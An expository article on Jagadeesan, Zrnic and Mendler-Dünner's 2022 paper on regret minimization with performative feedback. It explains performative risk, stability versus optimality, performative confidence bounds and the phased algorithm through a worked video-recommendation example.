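# Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback: the 2022 paper by Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner

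## Learning when the deployed model changes the data

In machine learning theory, performative prediction is the study of predictive models whose use changes the outcomes they predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that predicts a quick trip along a side road sends drivers there, and the road fills up. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution whichever model is in use, which rules out both effects. In *Performative Prediction* (2021), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped that assumption and supplied most of the definitions below.

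Nobody knows how a population will respond to a model before it is deployed, so searching for a good model means deploying candidates on real people, including some that turn out to be bad. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, which Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2022, studies how small the regret of this search can be. Regret is the total loss that a sequence of deployed models incurs beyond what the best model would have incurred. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that, apart from a term for sampling error, regret can depend only on how strongly the data respond to the model, however irregular the risk is as a function of the model's parameters. They use the fact that data from one deployment also bound the risk of models that nobody has deployed.

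Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner use travel-time forecasting as their everyday example. Forecasts influence which road drivers take, and those choices determine how long the trips last. The operator can hardly work out the new travel times before the forecasts go live. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe traffic forecasts as potentially self-negating, since a prediction of light traffic attracts the cars that make it wrong. Recommendations tend to be self-fulfilling. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

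### From a model to its risk

The learner, which is the theory's word for whoever chooses the model, picks a parameter vector θ from a set of candidates. Deploying θ produces data with distribution D(θ), and the rule that assigns a distribution to every θ is the distribution map. The learner does not know this map. What the learner does know is the loss function ℓ(z; θ), a number between 0 and 1 that scores model θ on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

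PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model enters this formula twice, once through the loss and once through the data. A one-parameter example, a close relative of a biased coin that Perdomo and colleagues use, makes the double role concrete. A platform offers a video to its visitors. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the forecast chance that a visitor plays the video, and a higher forecast earns the video a better spot on the page. Let z be 1 if the visitor plays it and 0 otherwise, and suppose that

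z = 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.25θ,

ℓ(z; θ) = ½ + ½θ² − zθ.

The loss is half the squared error of the forecast, plus a fixed penalty of ½ if the visitor does not play the video. It is therefore ½(1 − θ)² for a visitor who plays the video and ½θ² + ½ for one who does not. The platform can lower its loss both by forecasting more accurately and by getting more visitors to play the video.

The expected value of z under D(θ) is 0.2 + 0.25θ. Putting that into the loss gives

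PR(θ) = ½ + ½θ² − (0.2 + 0.25θ)θ = ½ + 0.25θ² − 0.2θ.

The slope of this curve, 0.5θ − 0.2, is zero at θ = 0.4, where the risk is 0.46. That model is the performative optimum. It is not an accurate forecast: with θ = 0.4 in place, only 30% of visitors play the video. Overstating the chance pays here because the better spot brings in extra plays. (A performatively stable model, which is the best choice for the data it produces, is a different number in this example.)

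To separate the two roles of θ, the theory uses the decoupled performative risk,

DPR(θ, θ') = E[ℓ(z; θ')], with z drawn from D(θ).

This is the expected loss of model θ' on data produced by deploying θ. The deployed model is the first argument here, but some later papers, including *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), put it second. When both arguments are the same model, DPR equals PR.

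Suppose the platform has deployed θ = 0, so that 20% of visitors play the video. On those data, the model θ' = 0.4 has an expected loss of ½ + 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.50, but deploying it would give a risk of 0.46. The difference of 0.04 comes entirely from the change in visitors' behavior, and no amount of data gathered under θ = 0 would reveal it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "steering" for reducing risk by changing behavior, as opposed to "learning", which means fitting the current data.

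### How strongly the data respond

Some limit on the response is necessary, or one deployment would carry no information about any other. The limit that the paper adopts is called ε-sensitivity. For every pair of models,

W(D(θ), D(θ')) ≤ ε‖θ − θ'‖,

where W is the Wasserstein-1 distance: the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other, counting work as the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. In the video example, going from θ = 0 to θ = 1 moves 0.25 of the probability from z = 0 to z = 1, a distance of one. Smaller steps move proportionally less, so ε = 0.25. The definition registers only the size of the shift, so it treats self-fulfilling and self-negating forecasts alike.

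For a traffic app, Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest thinking of ε as proportional to the number of users. Simulations partly support this. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome while raising the share of vehicles that follow an app's directions from zero to 100%. In heavy traffic, full adoption cut the number of road segments in use by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome, depending on the app. But the relation was not linear, since the number of segments in use rose slightly until adoption reached somewhere between 25% and 50%. The experiment also varied the number of drivers following the app and kept the routing models fixed, whereas ε describes what happens when the model changes and the number of users stays the same. Proportionality is a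 reasonable first guess, but these figures can't be used to estimate ε.

The constant L_z bounds how fast the loss changes with the data point z when the model θ is fixed, and L_θ bounds how fast it changes with θ when z is fixed. In the example, switching z from 0 to 1 changes the loss by θ, which is at most 1, so L_z = 1. The slope of the loss in θ is θ − z, which lies between −1 and 1, so L_θ = 1.

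Together the constants limit how steep the performative risk can be. A step from θ to θ' changes the loss on a given data point by at most L_θ times the length of the step. It also changes the data, which alters the expected loss by at most εL_z times the length of the step. The performative risk therefore changes at a rate of at most L_θ + εL_z, which is 1.25 in the example. Only 0.25 of this comes from how visitors respond. The other 1 comes from the loss function, which the platform already knows.

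### Regret over a sequence of deployments

Learning proceeds in rounds. In round t the learner deploys a model θ_t, collects m_0 independent samples from D(θ_t), and bears the risk PR(θ_t). The number m_0 reflects the rhythm of the business: if a firm updates its model every Monday, m_0 is the number of observations it gathers in a week. After T deployments, the performative regret is

Reg(T) = Σ (E[PR(θ_t)] − PR(θ_PO)), summed over t = 1, …, T,

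where θ_PO is the performative optimum and the expectation averages over any randomness in the choice of models. In the video example, a deployment of θ adds 0.25(θ − 0.4)² to the total. Ten weeks at θ = 0 cost 0.4, and ten weeks at θ = 1 cost 0.9.

Regret counts every week, including those the learner spends on experiments. A method that deploys many terrible models before finding the optimum therefore scores badly, which is appropriate when the experiments affect people. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than T, because the average excess per deployment then shrinks toward zero.

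### Bandit feedback and performative feedback

Choosing which model to deploy looks like a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machine arms with unknown average payouts and learns about an arm only by pulling it. Time spent on poor arms reduces the gambler's winnings, but so does settling too early on a mediocre one. The continuum-armed version has infinitely many arms, one for each point of a continuous set. No gambler can try them all, so the standard methods assume that neighboring arms have similar average payouts, with a known limit on how fast the average can change from one arm to the next. In model selection, each θ is an arm, the average loss over the m_0 samples is a noisy measurement of PR(θ), and L_θ + εL_z is the limit on the rate of change.

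Performative feedback gives the learner more information than bandit feedback, which is only a noisy value of the loss of the option just tried. The learner sees the samples themselves and can use the known loss function to compute any other model's loss on them.

In the video example, suppose the platform deploys θ = 0 for a week and has 100 visitors. The loss at θ = 0 is exactly ½ whether or not a visitor plays the video, so a learner who records only losses finds out that this model has a loss of 0.50 but learns nothing about demand. If the learner also sees the samples and, for instance, 20 visitors pressed play, it can compute ½ + ½θ'² − 0.2θ' for every candidate θ'. This gives an unbiased estimate of DPR(0, θ') for every θ' from a single deployment. DPR(0, θ') can still differ from PR(θ'), because visitors would behave differently under θ'. Apart from sampling error, that difference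 is all the learner still has to find out, and ε limits how large it can be.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. They describe the setting as close to a continuum-armed bandit, except that the learner observes both the distribution an action produces and the resulting risk.

The contrast is starkest when the data do not respond to the model at all. If the coefficient 0.25 in the example is set to zero, each visitor plays the video with probability 0.2 whatever the forecast. Then ε = 0, and data gathered under one model are valid for all of them. The risk becomes ½ + ½θ² − 0.2θ, which is smallest at θ = 0.2. If a platform watches 100 visitors under any model and then adopts the observed share of plays as its forecast, its risk is on average only 0.0008 above the minimum. After that one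 deployment, the only remaining error is sampling error, which would shrink with more visitors.

A bandit learner in the same situation still has to explore to map the risk function, which the other learner could have calculated. It can use only the fact that the risk changes at a rate of at most L_θ + εL_z, which is still 1. Even with noiseless readings, guaranteeing a risk within 0.05 of the best requires, in the worst case, trying ten models spaced evenly across the interval. With ten parameters instead of one, a grid with ten values for each parameter has ten billion points.

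L_θ is irrelevant when ε = 0, so Jagadeesan and colleagues ask whether regret can scale with εL_z alone for any ε. In the example, that would reduce the constant from 1.25 to 0.25. The difference matters more for a loss that jumps when a parameter crosses some threshold. Such a loss has no finite L_θ, so the usual bandit guarantee does not apply, even though εL_z may be modest.

### A population without memory

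The framework is simple because it makes the strong assumption that the distribution map never changes, so a given model always yields the same distribution. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as the environment reacting to each model as if it were the first one deployed. The environment must also finish reacting before the samples can be used. This may take hours for a navigation app but years for a bank, because loan applicants need time to work out what the new model rewards.

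If people respond slowly to a new model, the data collected after it is deployed partly reflect the previous model. Suppose visitors to the video platform adjust only halfway in the first week. After a switch from θ = 0 to θ = 0.4, the share of plays rises from 20% to 25% instead of 30%, and the platform underestimates what the new model achieves. Data from more visitors that week would not correct the error, because those visitors would also have adjusted only halfway. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a stateful variant of the theory, due to Brown and colleagues, in which the next distribution depends on both the current distribution and the deployed model.

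The framework also doesn't allow for data that change for reasons unrelated to the deployed model, such as seasons or a new competitor. Lee and Zrnic note that earlier work on performative regret assumes a fixed distribution map. In their setting, the data are a mixture of a part that responds to the deployed model and a part that changes over time regardless, so the best model can change from week to week.

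## Why a stable model can still have high regret

When a model's predictions deteriorate because the data have shifted, the usual remedy is to collect new data, fit the model again and deploy the result. If the new model shifts the data too, the operator soon has to repeat the exercise. Perdomo and colleagues call this cycle repeated risk minimization. Each round replaces the deployed model θ with

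G(θ) = the model θ' that minimizes DPR(θ, θ').

A model is performatively stable if no other candidate fits the data from its deployment better, so retraining on that data returns the same model. But performative regret depends on the data that other models would have produced, which retraining does not use.

### How retraining settles

In the video example, the best forecast for a given set of data is the observed share of plays, so G(θ) = 0.2 + 0.25θ. Starting from θ = 0, the platform deploys 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and its forecasts approach 0.2667. When it deploys that forecast, 26.67% of visitors play the video, so the forecast is accurate and the model is stable.

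Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point if the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth, and the population responds weakly enough that ε is below γ/β. Strong convexity means that the slope of the loss in θ rises at a rate of at least γ. Smoothness means that this slope changes by at most β per unit of change in the data point or in θ. In the example, the slope is θ − z, so γ = β = 1, and ε = 0.25 is well below the limit of 1.

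The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. On the data from φ, the expected slope of the loss is zero at G(φ), because G(φ) is the minimizer (leaving aside minimizers at the edge of the allowed range). Replacing the data from φ with the data from θ moves the distribution by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the slope at G(φ) changes by at most βε‖θ − φ‖. On the data from θ, however, the slope is zero at G(θ) and grows at a rate of at least γ with the distance from that point. At G(φ) it must therefore be at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖. Together these give

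‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two models to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining therefore leaves exactly one model unchanged. In the example the factor is 0.25, so each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to that model.

Without strong convexity, retraining may never converge. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss βzθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and data that always equal εθ. This loss is convex but not strongly convex, and retraining from any model except 0 alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

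### Learning and steering

The stable model in the video example has a risk of 0.4644, against 0.46 for the performative optimum at θ = 0.4. Each round adds the difference of 0.0044 to the regret, which therefore grows linearly and reaches about 44 after 10,000 rounds. Collecting more samples would not help, because retraining has already converged to the stable model rather than the optimum. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that stable models usually do not minimize performative risk, so procedures that converge to them do not achieve sublinear regret.

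Retraining does very well when measured against the stable model. If it starts from θ = 0, its total excess risk over the stable model is 0.043, no matter how long it runs. Lee and Zrnic call this performative stability regret and show that it stays bounded under the conditions above.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk in a way that shows what retraining misses. If φ is the deployed model and θ is a candidate to replace it, then

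PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [PR(θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

DPR(φ, θ) is the candidate's loss on current data, which learning reduces. The bracket is the change in loss when the candidate moves the data, which is steering. Switching from 0.2667 to 0.4 raises the loss on current data by 0.0089, from 0.4644 to 0.4733. The share of plays then rises from 26.7% to 30%, which lowers the loss by 0.0133. The net gain of 0.0044 comes entirely from steering. Retraining misses this gain because every alternative to 0.2667 has a higher loss on the current data.

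The same split limits how far apart the stable model and the optimum can be. Call the distance between them d. By strong convexity, moving from the stable model to the optimum raises the loss on current data by at least γd²/2. Steering can recover at most L_zεd. The optimum has the lower risk overall, so γd²/2 cannot exceed L_zεd, and therefore

d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

Perdomo and colleagues prove this bound on the distance between any stable model and any optimum. In the example, the bound is 0.5, while the true distance is 0.133. The risk changes by at most L_θ + εL_z = 1.25 per unit of distance, so the bound guarantees only that the stable model's risk is within 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 of the minimum, which is a weak guarantee for a loss between 0 and 1.

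The gap can also be large. Suppose visitors responded three times as strongly, so that the share of plays was 0.2 + 0.75θ. Retraining would still converge, to θ = 0.8 with a risk of 0.18, but the optimum would be θ = 1 with a risk of 0.05. Regret would reach 1,300 over 10,000 rounds, and the distance bound of 1.5 would exceed the length of the entire model interval.

A stable model can even be the worst one available. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct an example in which deploying model θ always produces data z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. The performative risk is then (γ/2 − εβ)θ². With γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, this equals −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so it converges to θ = 0. The gap between this model's risk and the lowest achievable risk grows without limit as the range of allowed models widens.

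### Two kinds of regret

Much of online learning theory, which studies decisions made on data that arrive in sequence, aims at low external regret. This is the total excess loss over the best single model, judged on the data that were actually observed. Averaging out sampling noise, it is

Σ DPR(θ_t, θ_t) − min over θ' of Σ DPR(θ_t, θ'), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Performative regret evaluates the comparison model θ' on the data that θ' itself would produce, whereas standard regret evaluates it on data that other models produced, as if people would have behaved the same way under θ'.

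If the platform deploys 0.4 forever, its performative regret is zero. Its external regret still grows by 0.005 per round, because 30% of visitors play the video, and on those data a forecast of 0.3 would have a loss of 0.455 instead of 0.46. Switching to 0.3 would not achieve this lower loss, because the share of plays would fall to 27.5% and the risk would rise to 0.4625.

No sequence of deployments can keep both regrets low in this example. If the deployed models have mean m and variance v, the average regrets per round are

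external: 0.25v + 0.28125(m − 0.2667)²,

performative: 0.25v + 0.25(m − 0.4)².

Driving the external average to zero requires the models to concentrate at 0.2667, whereas the performative average vanishes only if they concentrate at 0.4.

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, had already proved such a conflict for spam filters, where senders alter their emails to get past whichever filter is in use. They use the term Stackelberg regret for the counterpart of performative regret. Their proof uses two filters, here called A and B, with these error rates:

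| | Emails altered in response to A | Emails altered in response to B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by filter A | 20% | 90% |
| Errors by filter B | 5% | 25% |

Filter A is the better one to deploy, since it misclassifies 20% of the emails that senders write in response to it, while B misclassifies 25% of those written in response to B. But B would misclassify only 5% of the emails written for A, so always using A adds 0.15 to external regret each round. A company that retrained would switch to B and stay there, because A performs very badly on the emails written for B. Its external regret would be zero, but its Stackelberg regret would grow by 0.05 per round.

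### Stability for any population

Low external regret does guarantee stability, under weak assumptions. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) consider a learner who runs an online algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of the T resulting models at random for each prediction. This random mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower expected loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that, in expectation, the mixture misses this condition by at most the algorithm's external regret divided by T, so it becomes stable if average external regret goes to zero.

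The proof uses the fact that, in each round, the observed difference in loss between the deployed model and a fixed alternative is an unbiased estimate of the expected difference on D(θ_t). The sampling errors therefore have an expected value of zero, which leaves only the regret that the algorithm already controls. The argument doesn't require similar models to produce similar data, so the result holds for any distribution map, including one with sudden jumps. Such jumps are common in practice. For example, when a school gives extra support to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, actual graduation rates jump at the cutoff.

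Earlier theory did not cover these cases. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. No single model is stable. Retraining on the latest batch makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1, with the maximum loss of 1 every round, while a forecast of ½ would have a loss of ¼. Farina and Perdomo show that training on all past data instead makes the forecasts settle toward ½. In this case, the resulting mixture is stable and close to optimal.

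Mixing several models also avoids a computational obstacle. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding a single, approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. This is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known efficient algorithm. The problem stays hard even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model, as in the video example. The hard cases have many parameters, though, and when there is only one we can solve for the stable point directly.

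The learner may have to deploy many models to build a random mixture. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number to roughly d log(1/α), where d is the number of parameters and α is how far the mixture may fall short of stability. The earlier method needed a number polynomial in 1/α. They also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture produces a single stable model.

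None of this lowers performative regret in the video example. The only stable mixture there deploys 0.2667 every time, so an algorithm with low external regret still ends up with performative regret of 0.0044 per round. Farina and Perdomo also allow any response by the population, whereas Jagadeesan and colleagues need a limit on how strongly it responds. Jagadeesan and colleagues allow the loss to be an irregular function of the parameters, but Farina and Perdomo's efficient algorithms rely on a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give an example of a nonconvex loss for which every mixture is far from stable.

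### The case for settling for stability

Stability is much easier to verify than optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple test: collect data under the deployed model, find the model that fits those data best, and check whether it does better than the deployed one. Apart from sampling error, one deployment is enough. The optimum in the video example, 0.4, would fail this test because 0.3 fits the data collected under 0.4 better. Confirming that 0.4 is optimal would require comparing it with every other model, each on the data it produces, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out.

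Firms can also reach a stable model just by retraining, which many already do. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends this to populations that respond strongly. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a part unrelated to the model and a multiple of the prediction. If that multiple is too large for ordinary retraining to converge, a strong enough penalty on large predictions restores convergence when the feedback is positive. However, the penalty also moves the stable point. In the video example, which does not need a penalty, adding one of θ²/4 would move the stable point from 0.2667 to 0.16 and raise the performative risk to 0.4744.

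Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to work out both parts of the response. The first round goes from 0 to 0.2, which gives the fixed part, 0.2. The second goes from 0.2 to 0.25, which gives the multiple, 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The platform could then jump straight to 0.2667. It could also calculate the optimum from these numbers, but only if the response really is linear.

Retraining can also keep stability regret low when the environment changes slowly. Lee and Zrnic show that if part of the data drifts for outside reasons and the population responds weakly enough to the model, this regret is at most a constant plus a term proportional to the total movement of the stable model.

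The loss function also may not represent users' interests. In the video example, it counts extra plays as a benefit whether or not visitors are glad they watched. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering to the power that platforms hold over their users. A platform may therefore have good reasons to stop at a risk of 0.2667. If it wants the lower risk, it must deploy models that fit its current data worse, and it needs a way to tell which are worth trying.

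## How one deployment rules out models that were never deployed

A learner needs some idea of an untried model's risk to decide whether to try it. The bandit approach gets this from a limit on how fast the risk can change, which in the video example is L_θ + εL_z = 1.25 per unit of distance between models. Suppose the platform deploys θ = 0.5 and, ignoring sampling error for now, learns that the model's risk is 0.4625. The risk of θ' = 0.4 must then lie between 0.3375 and 0.5875. These bounds provide very little information, because every model in the example has a risk between 0.46 and 0.55.

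But the platform has also seen that 32.5% of visitors play the video when θ = 0.5 is deployed. On those data, θ' = 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.45. Its risk can differ from 0.45 only because visitors would behave differently if the platform deployed it. Moving the model by 0.1 changes the share of plays by at most 0.025, so the risk of θ' = 0.4 lies between 0.425 and 0.475, and its true value is 0.46.

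### Performative confidence bounds

The general argument uses the split of performative risk into learning and steering. For a deployed model θ and a candidate θ', the learning part is DPR(θ, θ'), which the learner can estimate from the samples. The steering part, PR(θ') − DPR(θ, θ'), compares the expected loss of one model, θ', on two distributions. By a standard result, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the expected values of a function under two distributions differ by at most the function's steepness times the Wasserstein-1 distance between them. Here the steepness is at most L_z, and the distance is at most ε‖θ − θ'‖. Therefore

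|PR(θ') − DPR(θ, θ')| ≤ L_zε‖θ − θ'‖.

Jagadeesan and colleagues call the resulting ranges performative confidence bounds. Each deployment gives a range for every model. After several deployments, the learner takes each model's highest lower bound and lowest upper bound.

L_θ no longer appears because both expected losses in the steering part are for the same model, θ'. The bandit bound compares two different models, so it must also include a limit on the effect of changing the model. A learner with performative feedback can calculate that effect instead of bounding it.

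The order of the two models therefore matters. The survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues gives the upper bound with the models swapped, as PR(θ') ≤ DPR(θ', θ) + L_zε‖θ − θ'‖. That version keeps the data fixed and changes the model, so it would need L_θ. It fails in the video example with θ' = 1 and θ = 0.7, where it gives an upper bound of 0.505 on the risk of θ', but the actual risk is 0.55.

The smaller constant also reduces the number of deployments needed to estimate the whole risk function. If every candidate lies within distance γ of some deployed model, the learner can estimate every candidate's risk to within γL_zε. With bandit feedback, the error can be as large as γ(L_θ + εL_z). To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 everywhere in the video example, the platform would need 13 deployments with bandit feedback and 3 with performative feedback. The factor of roughly five applies to each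 parameter, so with ten similar parameters, performative feedback would reduce the number of deployments by a factor of about ten million.

### Discarding models

Most of the time, the learner doesn't need an accurate estimate for every model, because it can rule out the bad ones early. Let PR_LB(θ) be the best lower bound on the risk of θ. Let PR_min be the lowest upper bound on the risk of any model:

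PR_LB(θ) = max over deployed φ of [DPR(φ, θ) − L_zε‖θ − φ‖],

PR_min = min over all θ and deployed φ of [DPR(φ, θ) + L_zε‖θ − φ‖].

The optimum has the lowest risk, so its risk cannot exceed PR_min. If PR_LB(θ) is above PR_min, θ cannot be optimal and the learner discards it. In that case, the risk of θ exceeds the optimum's by at least PR_LB(θ) − PR_min.

Suppose the platform starts with θ = 0, so that 20% of visitors play the video. For any other model θ', the bounds are

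½ + ½θ'² − 0.45θ' ≤ PR(θ') ≤ ½ + ½θ'² + 0.05θ'.

The upper bound is lowest at θ' = 0, where it equals 0.5. The lower bound exceeds 0.5 for every θ' above 0.9, so the platform can discard all those models even though it has deployed nothing near them.

Next, the platform deploys θ = 0.5, whose risk of 0.4625 becomes the new PR_min. For models above 0.5, the new data give a lower bound of 0.625 + ½θ'² − 0.575θ'. This exceeds 0.4625 when θ' is above 0.65, so those models are eliminated. The platform can also now compare the lower bounds from the old data with 0.4625 instead of 0.5, which eliminates every model below about 0.093, including the first one it deployed. The remaining models include the optimum, 0.4.

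| Models deployed | PR_min | Left by performative bounds | Left by bandit bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.4625 | about 0.093 to 0.65 | 0.03 to 1 |

The bandit bounds do so badly because they can discard a model only if it is close to a deployed model that is worse than PR_min, so a bandit learner can't rule out the top of the interval without deploying a model there. Even if the platform deployed θ = 1 and measured its risk of 0.55, the bandit bounds would discard only the models above 0.93. With performative feedback, the data from θ = 0 and θ = 0.5 already show that θ = 1 is at least 0.0875 worse than the optimum, and the true difference is 0.09.

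None of this requires the risk to be a smooth or convex function of θ. Suppose the platform's loss increased by 0.1 whenever its forecast was between 0.2 and 0.3. The risk would then jump at both ends of that range, and the bandit bounds would no longer apply, whereas the performative bounds would rise by 0.1 within the range. After deploying θ = 0, the platform could discard the whole range, because the lower bound there would be at least 0.51 and PR_min would still be 0.5. The remaining models would form two separate intervals. This would be a problem for a method that follows the slope of the risk downhill, but not here, because the learner checks each model's bound separately.

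Jagadeesan and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a risk curve with several dips. Their bandit bounds use a constant of 3.8, and their performative bounds use 1.6, which is still conservative for that example. After two deployments, the performative bounds rule out a large part of the parameter range, including regions the learner has not explored.

This generality requires more computation. Finding PR_min means minimizing over all candidates, which can be very hard when the loss is irregular and there are many parameters. But these calculations require no further deployments, so they don't add to performative regret.

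### The algorithm

In practice the learner has samples, not exact distributions, so a model's estimated lower bound may be too high by chance. The performative confidence bounds algorithm deals with this by working in phases, starting with very rough estimates and refining them. Throughout, it maintains a set of active models, which are those it has not discarded. At the start every candidate is active. Phase p, counting from zero, goes as follows:

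1. Set an error tolerance γ_p = 2^(−p) and a radius r_p = γ_p/(L_zε).
2. Choose a net, meaning the smallest set of models such that every active model lies within r_p of one of them.
3. Pick a model from the net at random, deploy it n_p times in a row, and use the samples to estimate the expected loss of every candidate on its data.
4. Recalculate PR_LB and PR_min from this phase's deployments, and discard every model whose PR_LB is above PR_min + 2γ_p.
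5. Remove from the net the model just deployed and any model that has no active model within r_p. If the net is not empty, go back to step 3. Otherwise start the next phase.

The radius r_p balances two sources of error. Within that distance, the population's response can change a model's expected loss by at most L_zεr_p = γ_p, which equals the tolerance for sampling error. A finer net would require more deployments without making the estimates much better. If the population hardly responds, the radius is so large that one model covers the whole set for many phases. In the video example, one model is enough in each of phases 0 to 3, while phase 4 needs two and phase 5 needs four.

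The number of deployments per model is

n_p = (2C + 3√(log T))² / (γ_p² m_0), rounded up.

C is an upper limit on the complexity of the loss functions, which is roughly how closely the losses of some candidate could match random noise. C matters because the learner uses the same samples to judge all candidates at once, and the more varied the candidates are, the more likely one of them is to look good by luck. In the video example, C = 1.12 is large enough, and with T = 10,000 the platform needs about 130 visitors for each deployed model in phase 0. This number quadruples with each phase, reaching about 130,000 by phase 5.

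The algorithm discards models much later than the calculation with exact distributions, which discarded some after a single deployment. Even with perfect estimates, the platform would discard nothing until phase 5, when it would discard the models above about 0.90. The worst model is only 0.09 worse than the best, and the slack of 2γ_p first falls below 0.09 in that phase, to 0.0625.

Step 5 can make the learner deploy a model that it has already discarded. Suppose the net contains 0.7, the radius is 0.125, and the learner has just discarded everything above 0.65. The models between 0.575 and 0.65 are still active, and if no other deployment is close enough to judge them, the learner deploys 0.7 to do so. The harm is limited, because every model in the net was active when the phase began and so had survived all earlier phases.

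### Why the survivors are good

The algorithm works if all its estimates in every phase p are within γ_p of the true values. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that this happens with probability at least 1 − 1/T². For T = 10,000, the chance of failure is at most one in 100 million. The learner uses earlier data to choose its models, but it draws new samples each time it deploys one, so the choice cannot bias the estimate. For each block of n_p deployments, the chance of an error larger than γ_p is at most 1/T³. There are at most T blocks, so the chance of such an error in any of them is at most T × 1/T³ = 1/T².

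When the estimates are this accurate, the learner never discards the optimum. The estimated lower bound for the optimum is at most γ_p above its true risk. Without estimation error, PR_min would be at least as high as that risk, so with error it is at most γ_p lower. The lower bound therefore never exceeds PR_min + 2γ_p, the threshold in step 4.

The other guarantee is that every model still active after phase p has a risk within 8γ_p of the minimum. At the end of the phase, each active model has a deployed model within r_p, because step 5 removes a model from the net without deploying it only if it has no active models nearby. This is also true of the optimum, since it is still active. The proof compares the surviving model with the optimum through these two deployed neighbors:

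- The risk of the survivor is at most 2γ_p above its estimated loss on its neighbor's data, allowing γ_p for sampling error and γ_p for the population's response.
- That estimated loss is at most γ_p above the survivor's lower bound.
- The lower bound is at most 2γ_p above PR_min, or the learner would have discarded the model.
- PR_min is at most 3γ_p above the risk of the optimum. Two of these come from the distance between the optimum and its neighbor, and one from sampling error.

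These add up to 8γ_p. The tolerance halves in every phase, so the models that remain get steadily closer to optimal, but the guarantee is loose in the early phases. After phase 5, a remaining model can still be up to 0.25 worse than the optimum, a bound that excludes no models in the video example. The guarantee first excludes some models there after phase 7, when 8γ_p is 0.0625.

### The difference from zooming

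The bandit baseline for this problem is the zooming algorithm from *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2008). It starts with one arm in play. Each arm in play has a confidence radius, which bounds the sampling error in its average reward and shrinks as the algorithm plays it more. Distances are scaled so that the average rewards of two arms differ by at most the distance between them, and an arm in play covers every other arm within its confidence radius. There is no reason to try the covered arms yet, because the samples are not precise enough to distinguish them from the arm in play. As soon as an arm is no longer covered, the algorithm brings it into play.

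In each round, the algorithm plays the arm whose average reward plus twice its confidence radius is highest. One radius allows for sampling error and the other for the possibility that a nearby arm is better. The algorithm therefore plays arms in promising regions more often. As their radii shrink, it adds more arms there, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues call it zooming.

Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the confidence radius after n plays as √(2 log T/(n + 1)). Suppose the platform uses this method with T = 10,000, starts at θ = 0.5 and shows each model to one visitor at a time. After 47 visitors, the radius is 0.62. Dividing it by 1.25 gives just under 0.5, and θ = 0.5 now covers only the models within that distance. The algorithm must therefore deploy a model at one end of the interval, whatever those visitors did. It estimates each arm's reward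 only from that arm's own samples, so it never uses the data from θ = 0.5 to calculate the loss of θ = 1.

An obvious idea is to keep this procedure and replace the old bounds with the new ones. Jagadeesan and colleagues explain why that is difficult. The rule for adding arms requires nearby models to have similar risks. If the loss can jump, as with the extra charge between 0.2 and 0.3, no radius guarantees this. The learner could instead use a distance based on performative confidence bounds, such as

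d(θ, θ') = PR(θ) − DPR(θ, θ') + L_zε‖θ − θ'‖.

d(θ, θ') is the most by which θ' could improve on θ, given the data from θ. Swapping the two models can change its value. In the video example, d(0, 1) is −0.05, because we can tell from the data for θ = 0 that θ = 1 is worse by at least 0.05, while d(1, 0) is 0.30.

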